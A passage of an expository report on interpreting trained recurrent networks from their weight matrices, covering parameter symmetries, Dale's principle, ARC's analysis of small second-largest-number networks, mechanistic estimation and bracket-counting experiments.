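# Working out what a trained recurrent network does from the structure of its weight matrix

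## Recurrent networks, their weight matrices and what can be read from them

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Engineers have used such networks to process speech and text and to steer robots. Neuroscientists train them on the tasks they give to laboratory animals, to form hypotheses about how a population of neurons might perform those tasks. The internal state, called the *hidden state*, is a list of numbers, one for each *hidden unit*. The *recurrent weight matrix* W contains the strengths of the connections between hidden units and governs how one state leads to the next.

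A training procedure adjusts the numbers in W until the network's outputs are right. Song, Yang and Wang (2016), in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, point out that such a procedure typically specifies what the network must produce but not how. All the weights can be inspected, and Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, describe the weight matrix as the network's program. It has no comments or variable names, and it is long, since 100 hidden units have 10,000 recurrent weights among them. A *reading* of a network is a claim about the algorithm it runs, inferred from those weights.

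### The update rule

At time step t the network takes an input x_t and combines it with the previous hidden state:

```
h_t = f(W h_(t-1) + W_in x_t + b)
y_t = W_out h_t
```

Each hidden unit adds up the previous activities of all hidden units, weighted by its connections to them, along with the input, weighted by W_in, and a constant bias b. The activation function f turns this sum into the unit's new activity. Common choices for f are ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps every value to between −1 and 1. Another matrix, W_out, converts the hidden state into the output y_t. The matrices stay the same at every step, so any information carried from one step to the next has to pass through W. In many neuroscience models, each unit moves only a fraction of the way towards its new value at each step. Song and colleagues'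 model does this, and it reduces to the rule above when the fraction is one.

Training usually starts from random weights. The network runs through a sequence, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Since each state depends on the one before it, the training algorithm uses the chain rule to compute derivatives of the loss backwards from the last step to the first. Each weight is used at every step, so its gradient is the sum of the contributions from all the steps. This method of computing the gradient is called backpropagation through time. The algorithm then moves each weight slightly against its gradient and repeats the process on new sequences, often many thousands of times. Nothing in this process specifically makes the weight matrix easy for a person to understand.

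Throughout this report, the entry in row i and column j of W is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. Row i therefore lists the weights of the connections unit i receives from the hidden units, including itself, and column j lists the weights of those unit j sends. A positive entry is *excitatory* and a negative one *inhibitory*. Some authors swap the rows and columns, and confusing the two layouts reverses the direction of every connection.

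### A network of four units

A recurrent network of four ReLU units without biases is enough to show an algorithm in a weight matrix. Units 1 and 3 form one group, and units 2 and 4 form the other. Connections within a group, including each unit's connection to itself, have weight +0.5, and connections between the groups have weight −0.5.

```
order 1, 2, 3, 4             order 1, 3, 2, 4

+0.5 -0.5 +0.5 -0.5          +0.5 +0.5 -0.5 -0.5
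-0.5 +0.5 -0.5 +0.5          +0.5 +0.5 -0.5 -0.5
+0.5 -0.5 +0.5 -0.5          -0.5 -0.5 +0.5 +0.5
-0.5 +0.5 -0.5 +0.5          -0.5 -0.5 +0.5 +0.5
```

When the units are listed in numerical order, the signs of the matrix entries alternate like a checkerboard. Listing units 1 and 3 first groups the same entries into four *blocks*, or rectangles of similar values, with positive blocks on the diagonal and negative blocks off it.

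Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0.2, 1, 0.2) and no further input arrives. Units 1 and 3 each receive 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.8. Units 2 and 4 each receive −0.8, which ReLU sets to zero. The new state is (0.8, 0, 0.8, 0), and the next step leaves it unchanged because each active unit receives 0.4 from itself and 0.4 from the other. This is a *winner-takes-all* circuit, in which the options inhibit each other and only the strongest stays active.

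The blocks let us work out what happens from any starting state. If a and b are the average activities of the two groups, one step without input changes them to max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). The more active group's average becomes the difference between the two and stays there until input arrives, while the other group's falls to zero. If the averages are equal, both fall to zero. These results follow from the weights, and we can check them by running the network.

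### Changes to the weights that leave the function intact

Some features of a weight matrix depend only on how the network is written down, not on what it computes. One way to find them is to change the weights without changing any output and see which features of W change. Such changes to the weights are called parameter symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them and shows that the activation function largely determines which ones a network has.

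The numbering of hidden units is arbitrary. If P is a permutation matrix that reorders the units, then P W P^T describes the same network as the recurrent matrix W, provided that the rows of the input matrix W_in, the entries of the bias b and the columns of the output matrix W_out are reordered in the same way. The activation function acts on each unit separately, so the network passes through the same states with their entries in a different order. The rows and columns of W must follow the same permutation, as *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes, because the units that receive at one step are the units that send at the next. Reordering the units can therefore turn a checkerboard pattern in W into four blocks without changing what the network does.

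Reordering makes trained networks harder to compare, because unit 5 in one network has no particular relation to unit 5 in another. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for combining recurrent networks that different robots had trained separately. Plain averaging of the weights mixes up unrelated units, so the method aligns the units first. It outperformed the baselines by more than 50%.

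**Rescaling.** ReLU has the property that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A unit can therefore run at ten times its former activity if its incoming weights grow tenfold and its outgoing weights shrink tenfold. For a whole network, with a diagonal matrix D of positive factors, W becomes D W D^-1, W_in becomes D W_in, b becomes D b and W_out becomes W_out D^-1. Applied to unit 1 of the four-unit network with a factor of ten, this gives

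```
+0.5  -5    +5    -5
-0.05 +0.5  -0.5  +0.5
+0.05 -0.5  +0.5  -0.5
-0.05 +0.5  -0.5  +0.5
```

The starting state is now (10, 0.2, 1, 0.2), and one step leads to (8, 0, 0.8, 0). W_out scales unit 1 back down, so the output is unchanged. The connections between units 1 and 3 were equally strong before, but the one from unit 3 to unit 1 is now a hundred times as strong as the one from unit 1 to unit 3. Judging an entry's importance by its size would therefore be badly misleading here.

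*Synaptic balancing* (Stock, Harvey and colleagues, 2021) proves that this transformation preserves the entire mapping from inputs to outputs in a continuous-time version of the network. The paper also notes that the transformation preserves the sign of every connection in W, the position of every zero and all the eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches its characteristic directions). The weights of self-connections stay the same because the two factors cancel on the diagonal. The product of the weights around any closed loop, such as from unit 1 to unit 3 and back, is also unchanged.

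The sizes of individual weights still matter when the units are noisy. Stock and colleagues showed two networks with identical outputs that responded differently when noise disturbed their hidden units. They also proved that training with a regulariser, a penalty that discourages large weights, moves a broad class of networks towards a scaling in which each unit's incoming and outgoing connections balance. Weight sizes in these networks are therefore less arbitrary than the symmetry alone would suggest.

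**Flipping signs.** Because tanh is an odd function, meaning that tanh(−z) equals −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) derives this for feedforward layers, and it also holds for recurrent ones. Rescaling by arbitrary positive factors does not preserve the outputs of a tanh network because the curve flattens at both ends, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes.

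This matters a great deal for interpretations based on excitation and inhibition. If the four units use tanh instead of ReLU, the first group settles near +0.96 and the second near −0.96 from the same starting state. Flipping the signs of units 2 and 4 turns the two negative blocks positive, so all sixteen entries are +0.5. All four units then settle at the same value, and a matching flip in W_out restores the original outputs. The network computes the same function, but its matrix now shows one group of units that excite one another instead of two groups that inhibit each other.

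Flipping a unit's sign preserves the sign of each self-connection and the product of the signs around each closed loop. A flip can turn two units that inhibit each other into two that excite each other, but not into a pair in which one excites and the other inhibits. ReLU is not an odd function, so ReLU networks lack this symmetry, and the signs of their weights are much safer to interpret.

For a large class of networks, reordering the units and flipping their signs are the only exact symmetries. Albertini and Sontag proved this in the early 1990s, for continuous time in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* and for discrete time in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*. Their result covers networks without biases whose activation function is smooth, nonlinear and odd, such as tanh. Outside a set of exceptional weight values, if two such networks start from a state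 of zero and respond identically to every input sequence, they have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. A network of n units therefore has 2^n × n! equivalent versions, or 384 for four units. In a linear network, by contrast, f is the identity and any invertible change of variables gives an equivalent network, so a reader can learn almost nothing from a single entry of W.

However, the theorem assumes exact agreement on every possible input, while networks are trained only for approximate success on the inputs of one task. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) found that some large changes to W do little harm to task performance in small tanh networks.

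### Dale's principle

Neuroscientists often also require the signs of the weights to follow Dale's principle, the observation that a neuron either only excites or only inhibits the neurons it contacts. No column of W then contains both positive and negative entries. Song and colleagues enforce this by training a matrix without negative entries and multiplying each column by a fixed +1 or −1. In mammalian cortex, excitatory neurons outnumber inhibitory ones by roughly four to one, so a five-unit network with the same ratio would have four positive columns and one negative column.

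The four-unit network breaks the rule because unit 1 excites unit 3 and inhibits units 2 and 4. A version that followed the rule would need additional inhibitory units. The first group would excite one of these, which would then suppress the second group. The two groups would still compete, but through more units and a longer path.

Dale's principle also removes most of the freedom to flip signs. Flipping one unit in a densely connected tanh network reverses one entry in every other column, so those columns then contain both positive and negative weights. The meaning of "excitatory" is also unclear when activities can be negative, because a tanh unit at −0.5 lowers its target's activity through a positive weight. Song and colleagues define "excitatory" and "inhibitory" for units whose activity never falls below zero, where the words keep their everyday meaning.

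Networks trained under this constraint can closely resemble the textbook circuit. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let training determine which units excite and which inhibit, and trained the network to pick the stronger of two noisy signals. They grouped the units by the signal each one favoured. Weights within a group were mostly excitatory and weights between groups mostly inhibitory, as in the four-unit example. An unconstrained network showed no clear difference between within-group and between-group weights. On a separate set of 20 tasks, the constrained and unconstrained networks were about equally accurate, so a matrix without visible blocks does not imply a poor network. When blocks do appear, the constraint may account for some of their clarity.

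### Three claims a reading can make

To say that a network "runs winner-takes-all" is to make several claims that need different evidence. The distinction between these claims goes back to the vision researchers David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who in 1976 proposed four "nearly independent" levels of description for information-processing machines, as *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recounts. Marr's better-known version has three levels: the problem a system solves, how it solves it, and its physical realisation. For a weight matrix, these are what the network computes, the steps it uses, and the connections that carry out each step.

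The claim about what the four-unit ReLU network computes is that it picks the group with the higher average activity. The claim about its steps is that it subtracts each group's average from the other's, sets the negative result to zero and holds the positive one. The claim about its connections is that the −0.5 weights do the subtraction and the +0.5 weights do the averaging and holding.

A network can match one of these claims and fail another. If we weaken the connections between the groups from −0.5 to −0.05 and start again from (1, 0.2, 1, 0.2), the weaker group's activity falls from 0.2 to 0.1, then to 0.002, then to zero, while the stronger group's stays near 0.97. The same group wins, but the network now suppresses the other gradually and no longer stores the margin. The tenfold rescaling of unit 1, by contrast, changed connection strengths but not the choice or the steps. *Uncovering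 a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that much of the confusion over whether different networks learn "the same" solution comes from comparisons that mix up such levels. In networks trained to add numbers and keep the remainder, it identifies one abstract algorithm behind circuits that earlier analyses had treated as different.

Watching a network's behaviour is often a better way to learn what it computes than reading its weights. Herrmann and colleagues trained thousands of recurrent networks on hundreds of related tasks, then compared automatic analysers that took the weights as data with others that fed the network test inputs and used only its outputs. The analysers that used outputs were clearly better at the hardest problem, identifying the exact task a network had learned. But they cannot, even in principle, distinguish two networks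 that produce identical outputs by different algorithms. Claims about which algorithm a network uses therefore need evidence from inside the network, and claims about particular connections can be tested directly by setting those weights to zero and seeing what fails.

A reading also has to be shorter than what it explains. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a complete trace of the arithmetic for a given input is always available and is even a proof of the network's output for that input. Such a trace is correct but explains very little. The max(0, a − b) rule is a better explanation because it covers every starting state of the four-unit network in one line.

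An older approach, used by Sussillo and Barak (2012) in *Opening the Black Box*, is to search a trained recurrent network for fixed points, which are states the update rule leaves unchanged, and slow points, which it barely changes, and then study the nearly linear dynamics around them. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that the cutoff for "slow" is subjective and that the linear approximation holds only locally. In the four-unit network, this method would find (a, 0, a, 0) and (0, b, 0, b), the only states the network can remember, whereas reading W shows which connections hold the memory and which suppress the other group.

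## Deriving the algorithm from the weights of very small networks

The four-unit network was easy to read because its weights all had the same size. Trained weights are uneven and only roughly regular. The most demanding way to read them is to derive, from the numbers in the matrices, what the network does with every possible input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has attempted this for some very small trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers (networks that process a whole sequence at once) with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Each learned a simple algorithmic task.

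The task ARC has studied longest is finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The recurrent networks for this task use ReLU units without biases. They read the numbers one at a time, starting from a hidden state of zero. After the last number, W_out gives one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. Each test sequence consists of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. ARC analysed three of these networks and used what it learned to construct better ones by hand.

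| Parameters | Hidden units | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of the hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 units |

### The ten-parameter network

The second largest of two numbers is simply the smaller one, so this network has to output the position of the smaller number. ARC first rescaled the hidden units so that the entries of W_in became +1 and −1, which leaves every output unchanged. The trained weights then have this form:

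```
W_in = +1        W = -p  +q        W_out = +  -
       -1            +r  -s                -  +
```

Here p and s are positive and no larger than 1, while q and r are at least 1. Setting all four to exactly 1, and the entries of W_out to +1 and −1, gives ARC's hand-built network. On the inputs 0.5 and 2 it runs as follows:

```
input 0.5     ReLU(+0.5, -0.5)           = (0.5, 0)
input 2       ReLU(-0.5 + 2, +0.5 - 2)   = (1.5, 0)
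scores        (+1.5, -1.5)
```

The first position gets the higher score, which is correct because 0.5 is the smaller number. If 2 comes first, the hidden state goes from (2, 0) to (0, 1.5), the scores are −1.5 and +1.5, and the second position gets the higher score.

The same thing happens for every pair of numbers x_1 and x_2. After the first step, one unit holds x_1 if x_1 is positive, and the other holds |x_1| if x_1 is negative. The recurrent matrix recombines these values and reverses the sign, so at the second step the first unit receives x_2 − x_1 and the second receives x_1 − x_2. ReLU keeps whichever is positive, and W_out turns the result into scores of x_2 − x_1 for the first position and x_1 − x_2 for the second.

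W therefore performs a subtraction, although each unit inhibits itself and excites the other, the reverse of the winner-takes-all circuit. Someone who looked at W alone might think the two units keep each other active. To see the subtraction, one also needs W_in, which feeds the same number into the two units with opposite signs.

In the trained network the subtraction is slightly off. Suppose x_1 is positive. At the second step the first unit receives x_2 − p·x_1 and the second unit receives r·x_1 − x_2, which leaves three cases:

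- If x_2 is greater than r·x_1, only the first unit is active, and the signs in W_out give the first position the higher score. This is correct, because r is at least 1 and so x_2 is greater than x_1.
- If x_2 is less than p·x_1, only the second unit is active and the second position wins. This is also correct, because p is at most 1 and so x_2 is less than x_1.
- If x_2 lies in between, both units are active and push the scores in opposite directions, so the answer depends on the exact weights.

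A negative x_1 gives three more cases of the same kind, with q and s in place of r and p. So in four of the six cases, the signs of the weights and a comparison with 1 are enough to show that the network is always right.

All its errors come from the two remaining cases. Let A and B be the gaps between the two entries in the first and second columns of W_out. With both units active and x_1 positive, the first position's score minus the second's is

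```
A(x_2 - p x_1) - B(r x_1 - x_2)  =  (A + B) x_2 - (Ap + Br) x_1
```

This has the same sign as x_2 − x_1 for every such input only if Ap + Br equals A + B. Training brought the two sums to within about one part in 2,048 of each other, and did the same for the corresponding sums when x_1 is negative. The network can therefore fail only when x_1 and x_2 differ by less than about one part in 2,048.

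We can calculate the error rate from where the failures lie. If we plot x_1 against x_2, the failures fill two thin wedges beside the diagonal line x_1 = x_2, one for positive numbers and one for negative ones. Each wedge has an angle of about 1/4,096 radians, so together they cover about 1/2,048 of the full circle's 2π radians. Pairs of independent normal numbers are equally likely to fall in any direction from the origin, so the predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

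### What ARC counts as an explanation

ARC calls that calculation a *mechanistic estimate*, meaning a figure for the network's performance that someone deduces from its structure, without generalising from examples. In ARC's view, explaining a trained network amounts to producing such an estimate. A crude estimate is always available. For a network that chooses among ten positions, a person who has not looked at the weights could estimate an accuracy of 10%. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

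*Surprise accounting* measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. A fact that had one chance in two of being true counts as one bit, and a fact that had one chance in 2,048 counts as eleven. The total is the surprise in the explanation plus the surprise that remains once we have it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced the method in 2024 with a circuit of logic gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs is a separate surprise, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, adds one bit to the explanation but cuts the total to about 107. The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, and either a statement or its negation is always true, so knowing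 this removes the remaining surprise. Checking it gate by gate adds another 22 bits to the explanation, which brings the total to 23.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For the ten-parameter network, ARC counted 10 bits for the signs of the weights and 4 for comparing the entries of W with 1. Comparing coefficients in the four easy cases added 4 more, although these comparisons follow from the earlier ones, as shown above. The two near-equalities added 11 bits each. ARC argues that the total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation done by training, because training probably had to push the nearly equal sums together. ARC judged this rather than measuring it, but it is hard to see what else about this network would need explaining.

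The other way to grade an estimate is to compare it with sampling, which means running the network on random sequences and counting the errors. The squared error of sampling is inversely proportional to the number of sequences. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if its squared error is no larger for the same amount of computation. The estimate for the ten-parameter network easily meets this standard, since a handful of arithmetic operations gave an error rate that would take tens of thousands of samples to measure as accurately. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC adds noise to the network's weights many times and averages the squared error over the noisy copies.

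### The 32-parameter network

The case-by-case method quickly becomes unmanageable because every additional step or unit creates new combinations of active and silent units, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A list of all the cases would soon contain more bits of surprise than the weights take up, so it would no longer count as an explanation. ARC considered a complete list inadequate even for four units and three numbers.

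Its analysis of the 32-parameter network uses approximate symmetries to shorten the list. In the hand-built network for two numbers, for example, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the activities of the two hidden units and changes the sign of the scores, so checking every positive x_1 also covers the negative ones. The trained version would have this symmetry exactly if p equalled s, q equalled r and A equalled B. If these pairs are only close, the shortcut still works but introduces a small error. The task with three numbers has a related symmetry, because the middle number stays in the middle when all the signs are reversed.

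George Robinson and Jacob Hilton wrote up the details in separate notes that ARC published with the collection. Hilton's notes give two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. Both estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands this network but is less sure than it was about the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built network of the same kind that makes about 1 error in 10,000, compared with about 150 in 10,000 for the trained network.

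### A running maximum in the 432-parameter network

A ReLU unit is either active or silent at each step, so sixteen units over ten steps have 2^160 conceivable patterns of activity. Most of them may never occur, but ARC judged that going through the cases was no longer viable. It looked instead for units whose activity has a simple meaning, and found a pair that forms a nearly isolated subcircuit. ARC numbers the units from 0. After rescaling, the weights into units 2 and 4 are approximately these:

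```
              from unit 2    from unit 4    from the input
to unit 2         +1             +1               0
to unit 4         -1             -1              +1
```

Connections from the other fourteen units to these two are close to zero, so we can work out what the pair does without knowing anything about the rest of the network. Let M be the sum of the two activities before a step, and let x be the new input. Then

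```
new unit 2 = ReLU(M)     = M
new unit 4 = ReLU(x - M) = max(x, M) - M
```

The first line holds because M is never negative. The second uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, since both sides equal a − b when a is larger and zero otherwise. Adding the two lines shows that the new sum of the two units is max(x, M). Since the sum starts at zero, by induction it always equals the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative.

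The sequence 0.3, 1.2, 0.7 shows how the pair divides up the work:

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Unit 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier. Unit 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds that maximum, so it is active only when the newest number sets a new maximum. Neither unit alone holds the current maximum. Someone who recorded only unit 4 could easily, and correctly, describe it as a detector of new maximums but miss its part in storing the maximum.

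In this block, the weights from units 2 and 4 into unit 2 are all positive, and those into unit 4 are all negative. Each unit therefore excites unit 2 and inhibits unit 4, which violates Dale's principle that all of a unit's outgoing weights have the same sign. A network trained under that constraint would need another way to keep a running maximum.

### Maxima that leave out one number

Units 6 and 7 receive the new input with weight −1 and unit 2 with weight +1. Unit 7 also receives unit 4 with weight +1. Their connections from the remaining units are again close to zero. Unit 7 therefore computes ReLU(M − x), which by the same identity is the maximum of all the numbers so far, minus the newest one.

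Unit 6 does nearly the same calculation with an older maximum. Because unit 2 lags one step behind, it does not yet include the number that arrived just before the newest one. After step t, unit 6 therefore holds

```
max(0, x_1, ..., x_(t-2), x_t) - x_t
```

This is a maximum that leaves out x_(t−1), again minus the newest input. ARC calls such a quantity a leave-one-out maximum.

Unit 1 leaves out the number before that one. It receives the new input with weight −1, units 2, 4 and 6 with weight +1, and unit 7 with weight −1. The contributions from the four units at step t add up as follows:

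```
units 2 and 4      max(0, x_1, ..., x_(t-1))
minus unit 7     - max(0, x_1, ..., x_(t-1)) + x_(t-1)
plus unit 6      + max(0, x_1, ..., x_(t-3), x_(t-1)) - x_(t-1)

total              max(0, x_1, ..., x_(t-3), x_(t-1))
```

The total does not include x_(t−2). Subtracting the new input and applying ReLU gives the maximum of all the numbers except x_(t−2), minus the new input.

On the sequence 0.3, 1.2, 0.7, units 1, 6 and 7 are zero for the first two steps. After the third, unit 7 holds 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. Unit 1 leaves out 0.3, which doesn't change the maximum, so it also holds 0.5. Unit 6 leaves out 1.2, so its maximum is 0.7 and it holds 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. The difference between units 6 and 7 shows that 1.2 was the largest number.

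Leaving out one number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest value. A full set of ten leave-one-out maxima would therefore give the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest, but it would not directly give the position of the second-largest, which is what the task asks for. The zero in each formula also prevents these units from representing the second-largest value when fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, which happens in 11 out of 1,024 sequences on average.

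ARC extended the pattern into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and uses them to find the second-largest number. It needs 22 hidden units and is right 99% of the time.

### Why this account is incomplete

The hand-built network shows that leave-one-out maxima can solve the task, but not that the trained network uses them. The trained network has only sixteen units, so it cannot match the 22-unit design unit for unit, and ARC found no counterpart in that design for most of the sixteen. The derivation covers five units with relatively few strong connections. Most of the other eleven have dense connections, and no similarly simple formula for them emerged.

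The five formulas also use weights rounded to −1, 0 or +1. Each rounding introduces a small error, and the errors become more serious for units such as unit 1, which depend on several others. ARC did not work out how large these errors get.

The trained network makes errors on 4.7% of sequences and the hand-built one on about 1%, so most of the trained network's errors must come from something the design does not contain. Using the hand-built network's 99% accuracy as an estimate of the trained network's would be off by 3.7 percentage points. An estimate from running the trained network on 33 random sequences would typically be off by about as much, and one from a thousand sequences by less than one point.

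ARC therefore challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It would regard success as "a major research breakthrough". It expects that a solution would have to combine the analysis of individual units with the case-by-case method and symmetries that worked on the smaller networks. It also expects that an algorithm would have to carry out most of the analysis.

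### Attempts by readers

Several readers worked on the 432-parameter network in the comments under ARC's post. Their work is informal and still in progress, but it covers parts of the network that the original analysis did not.

One reader studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 by fitting a formula to their activity. It predicts the total input each unit receives from the other hidden units as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance overall, but closer to 95% for some subsets of the data. ARC's derivation fits this formula well. According to the derivation, when the numbers are positive, unit 6's input from other units should be the second-largest number if the largest has only just arrived, and the largest number otherwise. The fitted formula also allows mixtures of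 the two numbers, and it covers unit 8, which ARC's derivation does not. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour, and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

Another reader, Martin Keane, studied the network as a whole and found that almost every lesion, in which the activity of part of the network is removed, sharply reduced its accuracy. The five units that ARC derived are therefore far from sufficient, and a reading cannot ignore the densely connected units as leftovers from training. But lesions do not show what those units contribute. Keane provisionally sorted them into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons" based on their behaviour and the recurrent matrix, with units 2, 4 and 9 as special cases. Unit 7 made a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum, as ARC's formula predicts.

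Keane also set all but the two largest numbers in each input sequence to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. Its errors on ordinary sequences therefore seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers.

The comparator units behave differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. If the largest comes first, a different set of comparators falls silent for each possible gap between it and the second largest. If the second largest comes first, the arrival of the largest silences all the comparators. To explain the output, Keane proposes that the hidden state moves along a spiral over time, so that its angle records when something happened, and W_out converts the angle into scores for the positions. A shift about a quarter as large distinguishes the position of the largest number from that of the second largest. This would provide the second-largest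 number's position, which the leave-one-out maxima do not give.

A commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them by running the network, as Keane had done. In response, Keane worked out which units are active at each step. With the active units fixed, every step is linear, and multiplying the steps together gives a single matrix that carries the hidden state to the end of the sequence. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix has a magnitude between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number comes first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when the second largest does. The network therefore appears to use two rather different processes for what looks like one task.

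This is closer to a derivation than fitting recorded activity would be. But each pair of positions has its own matrix, 90 in all, and the analysis considers only the two largest of the ten numbers. The errors seem to come from the other eight, so the analysis cannot yet predict how often errors occur. Keane was also unsure whether the work met the terms of the request.

### How strict the standard should be

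ARC's standard is stricter than most researchers' because ARC wants to estimate how often an AI system would behave catastrophically, and such behaviour may be too rare to appear in any test. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew from the system's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability with about a million runs and multiply the results. A description that is roughly right about typical inputs would be of little use here, because the answer depends on exactly how the parts interact.

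This is based on a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. It states that for any type of network, some mechanistic method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling with the same computation, if given a short description of the network's structure. If such a method does worse than sampling, the description must be missing some of the structure. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.

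The strict standard also guards against the common mistake of accepting an account because it is satisfying. Without the comparison of accuracies, readers might conclude that the five derived units explained the network. The lack of a full explanation is especially significant because the network is so small. Large language models can easily do the tasks in the collection, so ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand such models fully must first be able to understand networks like these.

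ARC prefers to assume that parts of a network do not interact unless someone has pointed out that they do, and to revise its estimate when that happens. It does not demand a proof, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between every pair of parts, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question, which weakens the guarantees. In a small transformer trained to find the largest of several numbers, ARC's approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds other researchers had proved.

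Partial readings are still defensible, because claims about particular units and connections can be right even if nobody can say how the whole network finds its answer. The argument about units 2 and 4 depends only on the connections they receive, and almost none of those come from the rest of the network, so the pair keeps an approximate running maximum whatever the eleven unexplained units do. Keane's observation of unit 7 also supports the next step of the derivation.

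An explanation could also meet ARC's standard without any person understanding it. ARC expects that a full explanation of a large network could be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use it to calculate estimates, and nobody would need to read it. ARC accepts that "interpretability" may not be the right word for this. Someone who wants to know what steps a network takes could learn more from five explained units than from a correct estimate of 95.3% with millions of unreadable numbers. ARC's own interest is also mainly practical, and it notes that partial success could help with applications such as estimating rare events.

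Requiring full understanding would also leave very little to discuss at present. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial case of identifying the structure that training adds to a network and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag" for the programme.

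ARC has had more success with networks that have no learned structure. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for estimating the expected output of feedforward networks, which have no recurrence, when their weights are random. The method starts from the known distribution of inputs and approximates how each layer transforms it, without running the network on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) contains the proofs and experiments. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC has also launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on the method.

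The method works because the activities in a wide random network stay close to a normal distribution, so a few statistics describe them well. After training, much more complicated relationships between units can matter, and ARC expects to need extra information about which of these to track. ARC also expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder to handle than random feedforward ones, because applying the same weights at every step can produce complex structure by chance.

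## Training a network on a task whose mechanism is known in advance

ARC trained its second-largest networks first and worked out an algorithm afterwards. Researchers can also start with the algorithm, write down weights that carry it out, train a network of the same kind from random weights on the same task, and compare the two sets of weights. The written weights give a definite prediction about the trained ones, and the comparison can show that it is wrong.

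Counting brackets is about the simplest such task. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, studied a network with a single linear unit. At each step the unit multiplies its previous activity by a recurrent weight *U*, then adds *a* for an opening bracket or *b* for a closing one. Its activity should end at zero exactly when the sequence has equal numbers of each.

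They proved that this works for every sequence if and only if U = 1 and b = −a. The sequence "()" ends at b + Ua, which must be zero, so b = −Ua. Substituting this into the final value for "(())", which must also be zero, gives U² = 1. U = −1 fails because the unbalanced sequence "((" would then end at zero too. With a = 1, b = −1 and U = 0.9, the sequence "(())" ends at −0.361 instead of zero.

El-Naggar and colleagues then trained such networks to tell whether a sequence had more opening than closing brackets. The networks without a bias classified all their training sequences correctly. On sequences of 50 brackets, those trained on sequences of two brackets averaged 69% accuracy and those trained on sequences of eight averaged 93%. Training on longer sequences brought the weights closer to the two conditions, but the networks generally did not meet them. Comparing the weights with the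 known solution therefore revealed an error that could not be detected from training accuracy alone.

### Linear self-attention

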